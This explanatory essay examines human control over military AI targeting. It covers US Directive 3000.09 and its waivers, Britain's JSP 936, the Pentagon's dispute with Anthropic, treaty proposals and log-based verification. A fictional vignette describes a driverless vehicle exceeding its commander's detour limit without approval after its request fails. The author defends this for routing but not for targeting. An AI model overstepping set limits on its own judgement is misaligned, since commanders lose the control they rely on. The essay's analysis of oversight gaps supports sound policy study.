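Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace the idea of control. In *Meaningful Human Command*, they argue that control suits machines with little autonomy and a person supervising them. In war, an enemy can jam the radio link that supervision needs, and waiting for a person gives up the speed that makes autonomy valuable. They propose treating machines more like subordinates under mission command, the Western military practice in which commanders set the goal and let subordinates decide how to achieve it.

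The term comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed instructions modelled on the advance care directives patients write in case they later can't speak for themselves. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on military doctrine instead. A commander states an intent, limits and an acceptable level of risk. The machine then acts with what soldiers call disciplined initiative, and may pass parts of the mission to other machines.

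Their example is a fictional rescue. A wounded soldier needs surgery but aircraft can't get through, so a commander sends the soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks the partly covered one and orders the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour of 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, detects that it hasn't gone through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander later approves the detour.

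Taking the detour was sensible, because the soldier might have died while the vehicle waited. An attack on a parked truck is usually different, because waiting does little harm and a mistake can't be undone. If a weapon with no radio contact exceeded its limits because it inferred that the commander would have agreed, it would be doing what the French ethics committee ruled out in 2021. The rescue story therefore supports letting machines choose routes, but offers little evidence on whether they should choose targets. Hepworth and colleagues nevertheless suggest that their idea applies to all military AI.

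The story is also weak evidence for their broader conclusion that almost every principle of mission command they examined applies to machines in some form. (Mutual trust is the exception, because a machine can't trust its commander.) They wrote the story themselves, and the vehicle in it understands its orders perfectly. Real subordinates sometimes misunderstand orders, and a machine might do so in ways no soldier would expect.

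The dispute is partly about what "meaningful human control" means. Hepworth and colleagues define it as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, which is much stricter than the standards of Horowitz and Scharre or Wood. A commander who sets limits in advance already has control by those looser standards. The more important difference is the machine's initiative, which would create problems for both French measures. A machine that interprets spoken orders almost certainly needs learned AI, so a strict restriction on techniques could rule it out. Human validation would apply only when the machine reached a limit, and might lapse when the radio failed.

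One answer to the accountability problem is that a machine's deployment always results from a chain of human decisions, and that existing doctrine lets armies hold a whole unit accountable. This could work well for an internal inquiry. A criminal court would still have to find an individual who had the necessary knowledge and intention, and the machine's ability to act in ways no one specified would make that harder.

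### What each measure can achieve

Much of the disagreement disappears once people say what they want control for.

| Purpose | Technique restriction | Validation stage |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Makes error rates easier to measure in advance | Catches errors if the validator has time and separate information |
| Compliance with the law | Helps commanders judge where they can lawfully use a system | Lets someone judge a particular target in current circumstances |
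| Responsibility | Gives officials and engineers a decision to answer for | Gives the officer a decision to answer for, if refusing was a real option |
| Dignity | Helps only if it bars every kind of AI from selecting people | Helps only if the officer considers the person and not just the label |

The two measures complement each other on safety and law. An officer can recognise a white flag, which a restriction on techniques can't do. But the officer can't tell from one picture how often the classifier fails, and a restriction can rule out unreliable techniques beforehand. For responsibility, validation has the more visible effect, but a record of who permitted which technique may be just as important, because investigators can use it to identify people with more power than the officer.

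People have also long disagreed about whether the law is enough. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish those who see meaningful human control as a way to comply with the existing laws of war from those who want it as an additional requirement. They challenge the second group to say what would still be wrong with a weapon that met every existing rule, and they list three possible answers: nobody might be accountable when it failed, people might lose moral responsibility for its use, and one malfunction might cause many wrongful attacks. Restricting techniques helps mainly with the third problem, while human validation can help with all three if it works.

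People who judge by outcomes alone would put a human wherever that gives the best results, or leave the human out if that works better. Suppose engineers reduced the classifier's rate of wrong flags from 2% to 0.05%, so that it nominated 95 lawful targets and about 5 other objects a day. A careful validator who rejected 80% of false nominations and 5% of correct ones would prevent about 4 wrongful attacks a day but also reject about 5 real launchers. If those launchers killed more people than the prevented attacks would have, validation would increase the total number of deaths.

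This is a strong argument against treating validation as good in itself, but it depends on knowing the error rate. If snow raised the rate of wrong flags to 5%, the same validator would stop about 396 of 495 false nominations. Somebody who cares only about outcomes should therefore want validation until the classifier has proved reliable in the conditions where it will be used, and be willing to drop validation afterwards.

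Other people would object even to a classifier that never made a mistake. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, notes that ethical critics of autonomous weapons object to handing lethal judgement to machines as well as to machine error. Human Rights Watch argues that whoever decides to use force should take great care and respect the value of human life, and it wants human control partly to protect human dignity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that the Holy See is among those who consider it wrong in itself to let a machine control a person's life or death, however advanced the machine.

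On this view, restricting techniques without requiring human validation is unacceptable whenever the targets are people. Validation is acceptable only if the officer really decides, and a strict version of the view would reject even that. If software picks 293 people out of a population and an officer removes some of them, the software has still selected everyone who remains on the list. Only a ban on using any kind of AI to nominate people as targets would satisfy this objection. The French scheme could include such a ban, since it restricts techniques function by function, but its reasoning is based on risk and gives no grounds for barring a technique that has become safe.

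Wood replies that machines don't decide who dies, because they only execute processes that people have set in motion. This doesn't fully answer the objection, which is that no human considered the person who was killed. A better reply is that artillery crews also kill people whom nobody has considered individually, and few opponents of autonomous weapons want to ban artillery. Defenders of the dignity argument can say that an artillery crew chooses a place, whereas a targeting system sorts people by their characteristics and selects some of them to be killed. Whether that difference justifies a ban is a moral question that better classifiers or more careful validators won't settle.

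## Who imposes, checks and waives the measures

The 0.05% limit on the example classifier's false alarms protects people on buses only if someone can keep the classifier out of service when it exceeds the limit. In the United States, several officials share that power, and some of them can also allow the weapon into service despite the excess false alarms.

### From a requirement to a fielded weapon

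In an American project, engineers in the program office would write the limit after their hazard analysis, and testers in the same armed service would measure whether the classifier meets it. Two Pentagon offices oversee the testers. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering covers tests during development, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether a weapon works in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The director's office is more independent because it reports to Congress as well as to the secretary of defense, but it can't veto a weapon. In May 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff.

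Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of non-targets, twice the limit. The program office can retrain it, narrow its use, or ask an official to accept the remaining risk, here about ten false nominations a day instead of five. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, a program manager can accept a Medium or Low risk, a program executive officer a Serious one, and the service's top acquisition official a High one. All three are also responsible for delivering the weapon, so they know the consequences of a delay but have an obvious reason to find the risk acceptable.

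### Directive 3000.09

For some weapons, the service can't decide alone. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, adds a review by three senior officials before formal development and another before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third official is the research under secretary in the first review and the acquisition under secretary in the second.

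Whether a system needs these reviews depends mainly on who selects the target.

| System | Probable category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters software that ranks targets for an officer | Not a weapon system | None, because the directive doesn't apply |
| Armed drone that shows possible targets to an operator, who picks one | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Ship's gun that intercepts missiles by itself while a sailor can stop it | Operator-supervised, for local defence | Not required |
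| Munition that searches a square for any rocket launcher | Autonomous | Required twice |

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank doesn't. An operator who sends a munition to destroy any launcher it finds has therefore not selected a target. The French ethics committee accepted such munitions in 2021. The American rules would also permit them, but only after both reviews.

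The directive also excludes cyber weapons, mines and unarmed vehicles. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

The reviewers must confirm that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, "appropriate" is a flexible term, and the right level can differ between weapons and situations. A commander who decides where, when and why to launch a munition may satisfy the rule without approving each strike.

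The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. The reviewers check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that somebody will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. The directive defines reducing failures to a minimum as reaching "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and expressly not as reaching the lowest possible risk.

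The directive doesn't ban any AI technique by name. It calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can understand, audit and explain, and a lawyer could use that provision against an opaque neural network. It also requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data. The directive doesn't forbid online learning, but it doesn't require it, because retraining at a base would meet that requirement.

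The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons gives developers an incentive to add an operator's approval before each strike, because doing so removes the need for senior review. This is reasonable if the operator really chooses the target, but the directive sets no minimum time or evidence for that choice. A weapon could be exempt whether the operator spends 20 seconds on a cropped picture or ten minutes on the original video. A strict reviewer might object that the rushed operator hasn't kept the control over the decision that the definition requires. But a group of specialists advises on whether a weapon needs review only when the armed service or agency asks, and a service in a hurry may not ask.

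### Waivers and new reviews

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who conduct the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. The directive doesn't define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require anyone to announce it. A waiver covers the senior reviews and their checks, so three officials who don't run the project no longer examine the weapon. The general duties to test the weapon, allow human judgement and obtain a legal review appear in other parts of the directive, so on a plain reading they still apply.

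A weapon that has passed review needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers them. Sending a classifier approved for European summers into a snowbound country would probably require a new review. Weekly retraining is harder to judge, because each update may be trivial while 20 together produce a very different classifier. Under the directive, the weapon is compared with the version that officials approved rather than last week's. This solves the problem as long as engineers keep the approved version and test against it. Changes made after operational testing also require further tests to confirm that critical safety features still work.

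The French ethics committee also recommended in 2025 that commanders in the field be allowed to vary the level of automation. American commanders have less freedom, because they need specific approval to use or modify a semi-autonomous weapon so that it works as an autonomous one. If a drone's operators can't keep up with the targets it nominates, their commander can't drop the requirement for operator approval without that permission. The rule doesn't apply to headquarters software outside the directive, although that software may supply most of the targets.

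### The rewrite ordered in 2026

These rules date from January 2023 and may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No revised text appears to be public.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer "unnecessary barriers", but it also requires testing and holds commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. It contains no explicit instruction to keep or drop the rule on human judgement. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a quick rewrite. He asked how the department would protect troops and allies if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing, or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

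The same memorandum rescinds a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and its "associated guidance". A framework issued with the Biden memorandum had turned the 2022 promise to keep a person in the loop for nuclear decisions into a rule for agencies. It had also barred them from using AI to estimate casualties before a strike unless the AI was rigorously tested and overseen by trained staff. If "associated guidance" includes that framework, both rules have lapsed unless other rules preserve them. The replacement policy on AI in national security systems was also due within 90 days.

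Congress may put part of the directive into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The phrase comes from the directive, so a law would not make it more precise, but it would prevent the department from removing the requirement by issuing a new directive.

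Others want the rewrite to address the definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening them because people routinely use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, proposes the much larger change of treating the software chain that leads to an attack as a weapon system in its own right. The headquarters software in the table would then probably need at least the directive's testing and legal review.

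Someone has to check that new duties are carried out, and the Pentagon's AI oversight office is short of staff. The directive requires military AI to follow the department's plan for responsible AI. Government auditors cited in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the department had not completed 29 of the plan's 64 efforts by April 2026. The office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts in February. A council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other tasks, such as writing guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. With so few staff and so much unfinished work, the office probably couldn't examine many systems closely, though these figures don't measure the safety of any weapon.

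### Britain's broader rule

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive, JSP 936, applies to AI throughout the ministry and the armed forces, whether or not it is part of a weapon. *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, explains that the November 2024 version covers both robots and purely digital systems. Software that ranks targets for an officer therefore falls under JSP 936, though it probably falls outside the American directive.

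Britain defines the required human role no more exactly than the United States does. JSP 936 calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional debate. An accompanying British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". This goes further than the American directive, which does not use the word "control" when describing what people must be able to do. But project teams must still decide what involvement suits their context.

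Checking begins inside each organisation. UK Defence Journal reports that every major part of the UK Ministry of Defence has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance with the ministry's ethical principles. These officers can cover many more systems than a review by three top officials could. The weakness is that each officer belongs to the organisation whose projects need approval, much like the American acquisition officials who accept risk.

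The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, was not publicly available when *Supporting Resources*, a British research aid, described it. Without the toolkit, outsiders can read what the ministry expects of a project but can't check how assessors rate the risks, so it is hard to know whether a chain with a 20-second approval would pass.

### Weapons reviews and decision support

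Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine whether the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" they study, develop, acquire or adopt would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Britain and France are parties to it. The United States is not, but its own policy requires legal reviews, and Directive 3000.09 applies them to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including modified ones.

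A reviewer of the searching munition would check whether the weapon can distinguish launchers from civilian vehicles in the conditions where commanders expect to use it. The reviewer could approve it for open desert and forbid it in towns. The reviewer can't determine whether a particular future strike will be lawful, because that depends on who is there at the time. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result.

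Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support systems need such a review. Those who think they don't can point out that maps, radios and spreadsheets also influence attacks, and that an officer still has to judge each target. Intelligence software changes constantly, and reviewing every new version would overwhelm a small legal staff. On the other side, "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", and a program that nominates targets influences attacks much more than a map does, since the officer usually considers only the targets it proposes. If it wrongly nominates 198 objects a day, those errors greatly affect whether the resulting attacks are lawful.

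The second argument is weak for software that schedules fuel deliveries and stronger for software that nominates targets or estimates civilian harm. A ministry could separate the two kinds by how directly their output leads to an attack, as the French strategy does when it rates criticality. The ministry could then review the software again after a change that affects its error rate, and leave small changes to engineers.

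### A restriction sought by a supplier

Companies can also try to limit how armed forces use AI. In July 2025 Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these terms, and the dates that follow, from a federal appeals court's opinion.

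In January 2026 Hegseth directed the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei argued publicly that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

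The department's main argument was about its dependence on Anthropic. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the appeals court's majority, which said the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing functions that the department considered authorised. A supplier that controls updates does have that power, and soldiers can't renegotiate the contract if they discover a new refusal in the middle of an operation. There is also a democratic argument for the department's position, since voters can remove a government but not a company's executives.

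Anthropic also has a practical case. As the developer, it may know better than its customer where a model fails, and it had stated openly which uses it would not support. Publishing a prohibition is different from secretly altering a model, although the court was willing to let the department guard against secret alteration.

American law contains no general ban on autonomous weapons, so under the "any lawful use" term the main limit is Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite or waive. Under Anthropic's term, the department would also have needed the company's agreement to use Claude in a fully autonomous weapon. Anthropic's term would probably not have covered the example chain as long as an officer approved each attack, even if Claude had ranked the targets.

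Courts have ruled differently on the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic because the department relied on a separate legal power for each. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. According to Huamani, the judge concluded that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on procurement security. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review. The appeals court ruled on the department's power to exclude a supplier, not on whether AI is reliable enough to select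 and attack targets.

By then the government had turned the department's position into a general policy. The White House's June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without official approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. They may grant exceptions for at most a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, imposes no time limit or reporting duty on officials who waive the review of an autonomous weapon.

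### International proposals

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, proposed new binding rules for all states. The rules would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, they would restrict the kinds of target and the area, duration, scale and situations of use. They would also require effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

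The ban on unpredictable weapons restricts them by their effects, so it would adapt as techniques improved. A classifier that keeps learning during use would probably be banned, while a fixed network might be allowed in a desert its testers know well but not in a snowbound town. The word "sufficiently" weakens the ban because each state would judge its own weapons, and a state that wanted a weapon badly enough could call almost any test result sufficient. The separate ban on targeting people avoids this problem because it would apply whatever the error rate.

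Governments discuss rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In 2023 its expert group agreed that states must limit, among other things, the targets, duration, area and scale of these weapons' operation when the law requires it. A 2025 draft text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the term in the American directive, with "control", the term many other states prefer.

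In November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave the group two more years to draft an instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding. The United States and Russia had opposed a treaty mandate and have argued that existing law is adequate. The United States has also favoured voluntary commitments. By contrast, 42 states issued a joint statement in September 2025 supporting "meaningful human control", according to The Cove. Australia did not join them.

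France and Germany have backed an approach in which states would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other autonomous weapons. China's 2018 paper to the group focused on weapons that combine several features, including no way to stop them after launch and the ability to learn beyond human expectations. The learning criterion comes close to a restriction on online learning. But few armies would want a weapon they couldn't stop, so a ban limited to weapons with all these features would affect very little.

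Because the group works by consensus, a single state can block a result. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, for instance through the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The text would be clearer, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join. Either way, rules written only for autonomous weapons would not cover the example chain as long as an officer approved every strike, even after a very brief review.

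### What an outsider could verify

Nuclear inspectors can count missiles because a missile is large and takes time to build. An inspector could confirm that an armed drone had a camera, a computer and a radio, but a software update could switch it within hours from waiting for an operator's approval to selecting its own targets. To learn whether the drone waited for approval, the inspector would need its code, proof that it was running that code, and a way to detect later changes.

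Governments have good reasons to refuse such access, since a list of the conditions in which a classifier fails would tell an enemy how to camouflage its launchers. But secrecy often extends much further. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that, after the directive was updated that year, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had undergone or would undergo review. Publishing the number of reviews, refusals and waivers each year would reveal little about how to defeat any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch asked in 2023 for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, but without a published count, outsiders cannot tell whether waivers are rare.

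People with security clearances can check more. A law passed in December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report periodically, until the end of 2029, to the defence committees in Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Government auditors counted the empty posts in the responsible AI office and published the result. These domestic bodies are a more realistic check than foreign inspectors, but they answer to the same state as the military, and another government has little reason to rely on their secret reports.

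Logs could provide better evidence if later edits were detectable. A command could calculate a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of each day's log and send it to an outside body. That body could learn nothing about the targets from the hash, but if anyone later changed an entry, the log would no longer match it. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a similar scheme in 2013 for a treaty on autonomous weapons. After a disputed strike, or after the war, cleared inspectors could open a random sample of entries. If software had approved 5% of the nominations without human involvement, and the entries showed this, a sample of 60 would include at least one such case about 95% of the time.

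Inspectors can more easily prove from a log that an officer approved nominations without examining them than that the officer examined them properly. Approving each nomination within a few seconds shows that the officer did not examine it, but an officer whose screen stayed open for ten minutes may have watched the video or been away from the desk. Records of what the officer opened and which nominations they refused are better evidence, and results from false nominations planted as tests are better still. Inspectors would have to choose or check the planted nominations, because the command could otherwise pick easy ones.

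The fingerprint also proves only that nobody changed the log after sending it. It can't expose an entry that was false from the start, or a second copy of the chain that keeps no log. Inspectors could look for such a copy by comparing the log with strikes visible in satellite images. If the images showed 60 strikes in a district and the log contained 45 approvals, the command would have to explain the other 15, perhaps with records from artillery units that never used the chain.
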